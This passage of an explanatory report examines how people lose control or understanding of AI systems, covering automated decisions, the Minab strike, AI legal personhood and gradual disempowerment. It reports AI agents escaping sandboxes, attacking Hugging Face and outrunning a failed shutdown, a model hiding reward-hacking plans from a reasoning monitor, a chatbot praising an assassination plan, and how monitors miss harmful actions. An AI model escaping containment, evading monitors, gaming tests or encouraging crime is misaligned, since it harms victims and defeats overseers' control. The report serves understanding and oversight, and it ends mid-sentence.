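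If a company trains a model on such ratings, the model could learn to flatter people even if nobody at the company wanted it to, much as Harari says social media feeds learned to spread anger. The researchers tested for this with a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how often Claude gave disempowering replies, so the scoring did little to encourage or prevent them.

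A system can confirm a person's specific delusion, such as that the van outside her house is part of a conspiracy, only if it responds to her individually. Most older media could not do this. Television, for example, can only tell all its viewers that a conspiracy exists. The system does not need much agency, however. A chatbot that only answers questions, and so scores zero on Dung's scales of autonomy and efficacy, can confirm a delusion as well as a more independent system could.

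### What people can do afterwards without help

People who rely on AI may also stop learning to do things themselves. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey, in a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. Students with access to an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 per cent better on maths practice problems than students with only their books and notes, but 17 per cent worse than them on a later exam taken without the chatbot.

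Another group used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers and was meant not to give away the answer. These students did 127 per cent better in the practice sessions and about as well as the others in the exam. Relying on AI therefore did not always leave students less able to work alone.

Many students with the ordinary chatbot had asked it for the answer. A textbook with printed solutions offers the same temptation, but only for the exercises it includes. Bastani and colleagues found that students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned any less, so they were unlikely to correct the problem themselves.

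## Public decisions, legal standing and responsibility

When an official relies on a computer's judgement, the result affects somebody else, who usually had no say in whether to use the system. This differs from private uses, such as letting a chatbot decide what to write to a sister, where the user is mostly the one who lives with the result.

### How advice becomes a decision

Suppose a welfare office buys software that scores every benefit claim from 0 to 100 for the risk of fraud. The score can gradually become the decision even if nobody changes the law:

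1. Officials read each claim and treat the score as a second opinion.
2. Claims pile up, so a manager tells staff to hold every claim that scores above 80 unless they see a reason to release it. Holding the claim is now the default.
3. An official who releases such a claim has to write down why, while one who holds it does not. If she releases a claim that turns out to be fraudulent, she may take the blame alone.
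4. The office cuts its staff because few claims now need a full reading, and new officials never learn to judge a claim without a score.

To a claimant whose money has not arrived, the software is by then an actor, even if the office still describes the score as advice in its rules.

Something similar happened in Poland. From 2014, job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. Researchers attributed this to lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland abandoned the program in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it.

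A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial, and made release without money bail the default for those with low or moderate scores. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found in 2018 that the law changed how judges set bail, but that they gradually returned to their old habits. Judges have more authority than job-centre clerks and less to fear from supervisors, which may explain why they behaved differently.

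A low override rate can also mean that the system is usually right. If it makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases and officials override it 50 times, they may have corrected every mistake or none. It is more useful to check whether officials override the right cases. Maria De-Arteaga and two colleagues could study this in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers use a risk score to decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, because a software fault had produced some wrong scores. In 2020 the researchers reported that call workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they could not see the correct one. The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they did not depend on the score alone.

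Many governments require a person to review an algorithm's recommendations. Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies in 2022 and concluded that people generally cannot do the checking the policies require. The Allegheny workers are a partial exception, which suggests that reviewers need information of their own and time to use it.

### Diella, Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet and rid public tenders of corruption. Diella had started in January as a chatbot on the government's website, where it appears as a woman in traditional dress.

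Legally, Diella is not a minister. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the president's decree appointing the cabinet does not list it, and makes Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". The constitution requires every minister to be a natural person (a human being). When Rama played a video message from Diella in parliament, opposition members banged on their desks and the session ended after 25 minutes. Fortune (2025) reports that they boycotted the vote on the government's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber.

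A month later, DW found no evidence that Diella had a real part in any decision. Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist DW interviewed, called the system "just a chatbot". The government had not disclosed what data Diella used or who supervised it.

In a 2026 speech, published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said the government was ready to start building a new purchasing system. Diella would collect a company's documents from more than 40 public registers, so bidders would no longer have to gather them. It would also oversee the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of price limits and the evaluation of bids. According to the agency's summary of the speech, humans will still make the decisions. Rama has since announced a second assistant for the system, called Gjoni, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri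 virtual*. The government also plans 83 assistants to brief members of parliament on debates they missed and suggest responses. It expected them to be working by the end of 2026, according to McCarthy Tétrault, a Canadian law firm.

Diella has therefore had the title of minister but none of the power. No bidder is known to have lost a contract because of it, so it does not yet meet the criterion for an actor. That could change if it begins to rank bids. Members of a purchasing commission would still sign the contract, but they would be in the position of the Polish clerks. If they chose the second-ranked bid, they might have to explain why to an anti-corruption prosecutor. Records of how often commissions depart from the ranking would be better evidence of who decides than Diella's title.

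Whoever builds the system could also influence the ranking. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors have accused senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking bribes. They have charged the agency's director and deputy director, but had not indicted anyone by August 2026. The tender for Diella itself is not among those under suspicion. Even so, a program offers little protection against corruption if someone can bribe the people who write its rules. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, also reports concern in the region that politicians will blame such systems for unpopular decisions.

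### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children. It found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

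American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System to help choose targets. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that Maven also identifies which unit is best placed to strike a target and proposes the route of attack and the weapons. Anthropic's Claude was part of the system. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not create targets directly but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

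Several failures seem to have come before the strike. The building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and American records still listed it as a military site. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to the Chinese broadcaster CCTV's summary of American reporting. An analyst noted the change in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Three sources told CNN that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts.

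Officials and reporters disagree about how much Maven contributed:

- In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and that ordinary human error was likelier. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relied on sources who took the same view. A preliminary military inquiry put the error down to outdated target records at the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to news reports that Just Security, an American law journal, summarised.
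- In September and October, people involved in the Pentagon's review added excessive trust in AI to the causes. They told Bloomberg that Maven had included the school among its recommended targets and that some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, relied on its recommendations too much. Some had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir answered that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it.
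- David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He was giving his own assessment, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, according to Newsweek.

These accounts are compatible. People made the error in the records, Maven passed it on, and a person probably approved the strike. The error could have led to the same result without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had misidentified the building and its databases did not show the embassy's correct address.

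Maven cut the time needed to prepare lists of proposed targets from hours in earlier conflicts to minutes. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Several teams can check targets at once, but a person who has only a few minutes for each is unlikely to compare an old satellite image with a new one. Approval also offers little protection if the approver relies on the same wrong record the software used. Unlike the Allegheny call workers, whoever approved the strike may have had no independent information, although somebody in the American military did.

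The people who blame over-reliance on AI are anonymous, and so are most of those who blame human error. Both groups may have reasons to protect an institution or a product. The Pentagon's records could show whether anyone opened a current image of the school, how long the review took and how often staff rejected Maven's recommendations that day.

### Legal persons, legal agents and moral agents

If an AI system makes a decision in practice, one could ask whether it should also answer for that decision in law. Fourie separates three ideas that people often confuse when they discuss this:

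- Legal personhood is the status of being able to hold rights and duties. A newborn baby has it and can inherit a house.
- Legal agency is the capacity to create rights and duties through one's own actions. The baby cannot sell the house, but an adult can.
- Moral agency depends on inner motives, such as the intention behind an act.

He takes the contrast between law and morality from Immanuel Kant. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because he fears a fine does all that the law requires, but in Kant's view his act has no moral worth.

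Fourie then classifies agency by whether it is legal or moral, whether the agent is an individual or a group, and whether the agent is human. This gives eight types, which he labels by how widely people accept them.

| | Human | Non-human |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, moral | An adult (conventional) | An AI system that is itself to blame (controversial) |
| Individual, legal | An adult who signs a contract (conventional) | An animal or AI system with legal powers of its own (controversial) |
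| Group, moral | A nation blamed for its past (contested) | A company that is morally to blame (contested) |
| Group, legal | Co-authors jointly liable for libel (contested) | A company that owns property and can sue (conventional) |

Companies have legal agency even though they aren't human and nobody has settled whether they have morals. Lawyers have described corporate bodies as fictional persons since the thirteenth century. Fourie thinks that no AI system is likely to qualify as a moral agent, but that it may be worth considering legal agency for very capable ones. He means systems that take steps nobody programmed, so that no one can trace the harm to a particular human decision. He would hold the system liable in addition to its developers and owners. He points out that an employee is still a legal agent when she acts for her employer.

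The comparison with companies has limits. A company can pay damages because it owns things, and the threat of a fine influences the people who run it because they would lose money or their jobs. An AI system without property could not pay damages, and nobody knows whether the threat of a penalty would change what it does. Fourie acknowledges that working out how to hold such a system to account would be harder than granting it the status.

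### A company with no human members

Existing company law might already offer a way around the question. In articles from 2014 onwards, Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, described how an AI system could control an American limited liability company (LLC), a flexible kind of business whose owners are called members:

1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She writes an operating agreement, the company's internal rules, which says that the company will do whatever a certain program decides.
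3. She transfers the program and some money to the company.
4. She resigns, which leaves the company without any members.

The company would still be a legal person. It could own a bank account, hire people and sue them, and the program would decide when to do these things. The program would have no legal status, much as a company's board is not a separate legal person.

The main legal objection is that, under the uniform act that many states have used as a model, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern replied that an operating agreement can change this default rule. He also suggested that two such companies could own each other, so that neither lacked a member. Matthew Scherer, an American lawyer, answered that legislators never intended this result and that courts should not read the statutes to allow it. No court has settled whether the arrangement would work.

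The American law professor Lynn LoPucki accepted that a program could control a company with no human members, but considered this dangerous. He argued in "Algorithmic Entities" (2018) that a company with nobody to imprison would suit criminals, and that states would be slow to ban such companies because states compete for the fees companies pay to register. A simpler arrangement may matter more in practice, in which a company keeps one human member who signs whatever the program proposes. This would be legal and hard to detect.

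### Rights as a way to keep the peace

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argue that people should, for their own safety, give some future AI systems rights. In "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2024), they consider powerful systems whose goals conflict with human ones. Under current law, people may switch such a system off or retrain it whenever they like. Each side would therefore have a reason to strike before the other did.

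Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are illustrative, with the result for people listed first and the result for the AI system second.

| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People leave AI alone | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| People attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other side does, each side gains one point by attacking, so both attack and get 1 when they could have had 3. Salib and Goldstein would change the situation by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. The two sides could then trade repeatedly, and an attack would cost the attacker all its future trade. If each side values the next round at δ times the present one, and an attack leads to conflict in every later round, peace is worth more than attacking when:

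3 / (1 − δ) > 4 + δ / (1 − δ)

This holds if δ is greater than one third. Similarly, pricing programs keep prices high because a program that undercuts its rival loses more later than it gains now.

The argument requires AI systems to want something that trade can provide, though they need not be conscious. It also weakens as the systems become more powerful. If a system could gain 40 from a successful attack, it would need a δ above about 0.95 to prefer peace. Owning property might also give a system the means to attack, since it could buy computers and hire people. An AI system would also have to trust human courts to enforce its contracts against humans, which may be difficult when legislators can repeal its rights.

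### The case against legal standing

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, partly because manufacturers could use the status to escape liability, and the Commission did not adopt the idea. According to Catholic World News, Pope Leo XIV made a similar objection on 30 October 2026, when he told a group of AI scientists that rights or legal personhood for AI systems could obscure human responsibility. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight.

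Fourie's proposal avoids part of this objection because developers would remain liable. But if a court divided damages between a developer and an AI system that owned nothing, the victim might not receive the system's share. A law could prevent this by making the developer liable for the whole amount or by requiring the system to carry insurance.

It is also unclear how to punish an AI system. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, points out that if a court banned one running copy, its user could open a new chat and carry on. Withdrawing the whole model would affect millions of conversations unrelated to the crime. Salib and Goldstein's proposal is less exposed to this problem, because a court could take property from a system that owned it.

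Some American states have ruled out personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also exclude animals or features of the landscape such as rivers. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 went further, proposing to declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or serving as company directors. Laws that deny personhood only to the AI system do not clearly prevent Bayern's arrangement, because the legal person in it is the company. Ohio's proposed ban on AI directors comes closer to addressing it.

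### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. People usually hold a manufacturer responsible for a defective product because the manufacturer controlled how it would behave. Matthias argued that this reasoning fails for machines that keep learning after they leave the factory, since the manufacturer can neither predict nor control what they will do. In his view, society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

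One reply is that responsibility doesn't require people to foresee the details. A man who lets an untrained dog loose in a crowded park can be blamed if it bites someone, even though he couldn't have said whom it would bite. Similarly, a bank doesn't know which honest customers its fraud filter will block, but the bank knows it will block some, and can decide how many such mistakes to tolerate and how quickly to help the customers affected. This reply is convincing for familiar kinds of error, but less so when a system does something nobody had reason to expect.

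The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that automated cars and weapons act in collaboration with people, who set the machines' goals, monitor their performance and can update them. He concluded that we should look for responsibility among those people. His account fits most current AI agents, although the operator of the matplotlib agent had largely stopped monitoring it.

The law can also compensate victims without finding anyone to blame. Under strict liability, someone who keeps a tiger has to pay for the harm it does even if he locked the cage carefully. This can close the gap in compensation but not the gap in blame, which John Danaher, an Irish legal scholar, called a "retribution gap" in 2016. He thought people who want to see someone punished may pick a person who does not deserve it.

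Minab looks more like what ethicists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a bad result that each can blame the others. Analysts, database managers, commanders and Palantir's engineers each had some part in how the target reached the list. It does not seem to be the kind of gap Matthias described, because the wrong record was old, the building had visibly changed, and by CNN's account officials had received warnings. Better records of who saw what could help with the problem of many hands, but they would help less with behaviour that nobody could have expected.

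### An agent that hires people

AI agents can already hire people for physical tasks through a website called RentAHuman. Krook found an agent there offering to pay someone to hand its user a cold Pepsi at the door of a club in Barcelona. He considers what would happen if such errands were parts of a crime.

In one of his cases, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and gives it access to payments. The agent designs an illegal pyramid scheme that pays early investors with later investors' money. It hires people online to register a company, arrange its finances and organise meetings. Weeks later, the user discovers what the agent has built and is horrified.

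Under English law, someone who uses an unknowing person to commit a crime is guilty as if he had done it himself. In a sixteenth-century case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she gave it to their daughter without knowing it was poisoned. The child died, and the court convicted Saunders of murder but not his wife. Lawyers call someone in the wife's position an innocent agent. The rule normally places guilt on whoever planned the crime, but in Krook's case the planner is a program, which the law cannot convict.

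| Who | What they did | Criminally liable? |
|---|---|---|
| User | Asked for money and gave the agent access to payments | No, because he did not intend a crime |
| AI agent | Planned the scheme and hired the staff | No, because it is not a legal person |
| Developer | Built the agent | No, because it did not intend or foresee the scheme |
| Hired people | Registered the company and booked the rooms | Only if they knew about the crime, or perhaps if they deliberately avoided finding out |

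If everyone the agent hired was unaware of the scheme, nobody would be guilty. But a user who had asked for a pyramid scheme would be guilty even if he never spoke to anyone the agent hired. A user who discovered the scheme and kept collecting the money would also be in a much worse position than one who never knew. If the user had tricked the agent into ignoring its safety rules, the developer could blame him, but might still be negligent if it had foreseen such crimes and included no safeguards.

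Krook examines five cases with four parties in each. Of these 20 parties, he finds one clearly liable, ten whose liability depends on what they knew, intended or neglected, and nine not liable. The count somewhat overstates the gap in responsibility, because five of the nine are the AI agent itself, which cannot be liable in any of the cases, and because a court needs only one guilty person to hold someone responsible. The count also covers mainly criminal law, where prosecutors generally have to prove a guilty mind. In the pyramid scheme case, victims might still recover money by suing the user or the developer for negligence.

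A program can also encourage someone to commit a crime without hiring them. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot he had created on Replika, an app for making AI companions, that he intended to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot called the plan "very wise", and police later arrested him carrying a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle. Krook argues that a person who had said the same would probably have been guilty as an accessory, because English courts accept even a few encouraging words as enough.

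He proposes to make users and hired people strictly liable for commonly known risks, and developers strictly liable for public harm and risks to society as a whole. The case is stronger for developers, who can test an agent before release and spread the cost of accidents across all their customers. Someone paid £20 to book a meeting room has little chance of finding out what the room is for. Strict liability might make such people more careful, but it would also punish those who know least about the plan.

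The draft SAFE AI Act in the United States would put more of this burden on developers by making them liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). An investor who lost her savings in the pyramid scheme might then recover them from the developer without showing that it had foreseen the scheme. She would still have to find out which model the agent used, which could be difficult if the user was anonymous or had combined several companies' models.

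The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models and limit how fast their capabilities grow. It would not override stronger state laws. In early December 2026 it was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law.

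## How people lose control of a system, and how they lose understanding of it

In November 1988 Robert Morris, an American graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It spread much faster than he had expected, and he lost control of it even though he understood how it worked. He and a friend sent out instructions for stopping it, but the program had clogged the network and their message arrived too late.

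People can also keep control without understanding, as happened in October 2026, when OpenAI released 372 mathematical results found by AI. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions to many problems. A computer had checked the proof, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the next day in his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, that apparently almost none of the new proofs had been understood by any human yet. Nobody had lost control, because a proof has no effect until someone uses it.

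### An escape and a failed shutdown

People can lose control suddenly, when a system gets past the barriers around it or keeps running after they try to stop it. One reason to expect this is that avoiding shutdown is an instrumental goal, useful for almost any task. In 2026, OpenAI more than once lost control of models it was still developing.

In July, thousands of OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment for tests. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The company stopped the agents, paused training for two weeks and announced tighter monitoring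 in August.

The next escape came on 20 September, when an agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web without access to the live internet. The agent found it could still reach a DNS resolver, the service that turns a website's name into a numerical address, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring software flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for about two and a half more hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports that the shutdown failed.

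A system can be out of control without wanting freedom. The agent may only have been trying to finish its search, since asking a chatbot is an obvious way to find information. But it kept running for two and a half hours when it should have stopped, even though the monitoring had already identified the problem.

OpenAI then stopped the run and paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. Its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to run, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", according to a statement quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It had also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt, and monitoring did detect this one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the escape, calls rigorous safety cases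 an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings complexity that engineers did not face before.

The pause ended on 1 October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* summarises the changes that OpenAI described in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. A system called Control Room can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. If Control Room breaks down, the output of the most advanced research models stops too, so a fault in it should no longer leave them running. OpenAI also has teams of models try to break out of its sandboxes so that staff can find the gaps first, though it does not claim that the sandboxes cannot be breached.

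These events are good evidence that control can fail and that people can restore it, but weaker evidence that OpenAI has solved the problem, because most of the account comes from OpenAI. Kahn reports that an outside research firm, Transluce, found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and that OpenAI had not replied to questions about it. The models also ran on OpenAI's own machines, and a model that had copied itself to other people's computers would be harder to stop, as Morris's program was.

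How soon a halt system stops an agent also depends on how soon someone notices the problem. An agent that takes 200 actions an hour would take 50 in the 15 minutes before an alarm like September's, and about two more in the 35 seconds after an order to stop.

### What ten reviewers can see

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each take 200 actions an hour, and employs ten reviewers who each check 60 actions an hour. The reviewers see:

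(10 × 60) / (1,000 × 200) = 600 / 200,000 = 0.3%

If one action in 100,000 is harmful, the agents take two harmful actions an hour. Reviewers who check at random will catch 0.3 per cent of these, or about one every 167 hours, and miss more than 330 in that time. To check everything, the company would need 3,334 reviewers, more than three for each agent.

Reviewers can catch many more harmful actions if they choose what to check. Anthropic found that only 0.8 per cent of its customers' agents' actions looked irreversible. If the same share applies here and every harmful action is irreversible, the reviewers can choose their 600 from just 1,600 actions. Alternatively, software could rate every action and send them the 600 most suspicious. The table assumes that these include 80 per cent of the harmful ones.

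| Which 600 actions they check | Share of harmful actions seen | Average time between catches |
|---|---|---|
| Any, at random | 0.3% | 167 hours |
| Irreversible ones, at random | 37.5% | 80 minutes |
| Those the software finds most suspicious | 80% | 38 minutes |

Even with the software, more than 99 per cent of the actions that reach the reviewers are harmless. Each reviewer will find a harmful one only about every six hours, so they may start to approve actions out of habit, much as officials defer to risk scores. The software will also miss a harmful action every two and a half hours. It is most likely to miss actions that cause kinds of harm its designers did not think of, or actions an agent has disguised.

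Random checks are too rare to reveal how much the monitoring software misses, so companies test it on cases they already know about. OpenAI replayed situations in which a model had misbehaved, with new monitoring in place. The new monitoring caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those it missed to be minor. This is evidence about familiar kinds of misbehaviour, but it does not show how well the monitoring would catch new ones.

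Under rules OpenAI announced in August, staff must pause a run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, Fortune (2026) reports. This protects against overworked reviewers letting problems through, but it makes false alarms expensive. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that monitoring itself adds about 20 per cent to computing costs during development. A company whose competitors spend less on monitoring will be under pressure to reduce its own.

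### When nobody can afford to stop

People can also lose control gradually, when they are still able to switch a system off but doing so becomes too disruptive. Suppose a supermarket chain uses software to order stock for 500 shops, and the employees who used to do the ordering leave. The chain could switch the software off at any time without resistance, but many of its shelves would be empty within days. People who stop practising a skill because a chatbot can do the work face a smaller version of this problem.

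*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence without any such event, even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

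Kulveit and colleagues begin by arguing that institutions serve people partly because people direct them on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, but more importantly because institutions cannot function without people. This second reason is easy to overlook because it has been true of every society so far.

Companies need workers and customers. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the American economy, and wages have made up about 60 per cent of its income for more than a century. A woman can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and she has money to spend because somebody needs her work too.

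States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator depends on people who might refuse his orders. In 1917 soldiers in Petrograd mutinied after their officers ordered them to fire on crowds, and the tsar abdicated within days.

Culture depends on people because ideas have had to spread from one person to another. Harmful ideas can spread widely, but one that ruins everyone who holds it will eventually run out of followers.

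AI could remove each kind of dependence on people. Companies that let AI make decisions quickly and cheaply would outcompete companies that wait for a person. Employers and students would stop investing in skills they expected machines to take over, which would speed up the change. As less income went to workers, companies would have less reason to make what workers want. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain well off, perhaps because they own shares or receive an income from the state, but they decide less and less. In the more extreme one, people compete with AI for land and energy and cannot afford necessities.

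A state that taxed AI companies and used automated police would depend less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states funded by oil revenue, which can buy the loyalty of the powerful and have less need to listen to everyone else.

An example from culture is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these posts and articles became training data for later models. Other companies' models would then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it shows how a pattern can survive partly because machines reproduce it easily.

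These institutions can keep one another in check, as when the state regulates companies, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence works in the other direction too. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to shape both laws and public attitudes. Fixing the problem in one institution can also move it to another. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy what they needed, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. If the state protected people from machine-made propaganda, it would gain power over what they read.

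### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects to scenarios in which feedback loops always make matters worse and society slides towards disaster while hardly anyone fights back. In his view, people respond to what they think is happening as much as to what is happening. A rumour can make a sound bank fail because its customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of AI could produce protest movements, bans and sharp differences between countries long before AI replaced most people.

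Some of the resistance he has in mind has already happened. Poland gave up its program for sorting the unemployed after a court ruled against it. EconoTimes reports that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which the company's agents escaped from tests, and that the state wants a court to order safeguards.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They think people may notice the problem and still fail to stop it, because companies and countries that hold back will lose out to those that do not. The early signs could also be pleasant, since in their simple model wages rise at first and collapse only as AI takes over the last tasks. By then protest might achieve little, because the state would no longer need the protesters' work or consent.

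This reply is stronger for companies, which face competitors every day, than for countries, which have sometimes agreed to hold back together, as in 1987, when they limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. When people object matters more than whether they object, because they have the most power to resist while institutions still need them. Jedlička's criticism is therefore convincing about the early stages and less so about the later ones. His alternative is not very reassuring either, since he expects serious social conflict. He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life caused by the expectation of powerful AI.

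Institutions probably also have reasons to serve people besides needing them. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments take their interests seriously because they vote. Norway remained a democracy after it became rich from oil. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that both examples come from societies that still need most of their citizens. Norway also had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that strengthening institutions before AI replaces much human work would help.

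Another objection is that the owners of AI systems remain in control if every system obeys its owner. Power would then pass from most people to a few, rather than to machines. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could happen but think the owners might lose control as well. An owner who insisted on making every decision would be too slow to compete, like a supermarket chain that went back to ordering by hand. Whether this is true depends on how much time and money human oversight takes, and there is little evidence about that outside software development.

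The theory is a forecast, and most of its evidence comes from history and present incentives. Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to test it, such as measuring AI's share of the economy, how many major company decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. If AI became much more capable but these figures stayed low, the theory would look less likely.

### Secrecy, opacity and speed

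People may fail to understand a system because somebody is hiding the facts, because nobody knows them, or because there is too much to follow.

People can lose understanding of a system because its developer chooses to withhold information. When Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, it did not publish a model card, the document in which developers describe a model's tests and limits. Fortune (2025) notes that Google had promised at a summit in Seoul to disclose such information. A spokesperson said the company had tested the model, but outsiders could not see the results. A law could require companies to publish them. Outsiders can also track what companies disclose. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* awards Google points for the items it discloses, such as how websites can opt out of its data collection.

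Technical opacity is harder to deal with, because full access does not remove it. An engineer at a bank could print every number in its fraud filter and still not know why it blocked the payment for a particular dinner. Researchers can recover part of the explanation, as they did when they found a rough map of a maze inside a language model. A bank could also choose a simpler filter that its staff can explain, though the simpler filter might catch less fraud.

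People can lose control of a system that acts too fast or too often, even when every step is clear. In May 2010 American share prices fell by about nine per cent and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Regulators had the trading records but took almost five months to publish an explanation, much too late for anyone to act on it. Slower trading would have helped more than fuller disclosure. Similarly, any of the ten reviewers could understand any single action by the 1,000 agents, but nobody could follow all 200,000 actions in an hour.

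### The penalty that hid the cheating

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text, or analyze it with software, to find out what a model is doing. This is one of the best ways around technical opacity, but only if the text reflects what the model does. Fortune notes that research by Anthropic and others has found that it does not always.

Training can make this worse. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI describe a model that learned to cheat while being trained on coding tasks, for example by making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. It often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat, so a second model that read the reasoning could catch it. When the researchers penalised the first model for revealing such plans in its reasoning, it still cheated often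 but learned to leave the plans out.

This probably happened because training makes a model do less of whatever lowers its score, and writing about cheating now lowered the score. A model could avoid the penalty by not cheating or by not writing about it. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen a great improvement and might have reduced the checks.

Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers not to put strong pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning. They studied coding tasks, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere. Still, the experiment shows that people can lose understanding of a model by trying to control it. According to Fortune, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the company designs its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions.

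### A proof that people can check

Some results that AI systems produce are hard for people to find but much easier to check. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Aaronson and the computer scientist Andris Ambainis had posed in the late 2000s. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains that a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model found the proof.

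The conjecture concerns polynomials whose inputs are *n* bits, each 0 or 1, and whose output lies between 0 and 1. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, states it roughly as follows. If the output varies by more than a negligible amount, then some single bit has an influence on it of at least

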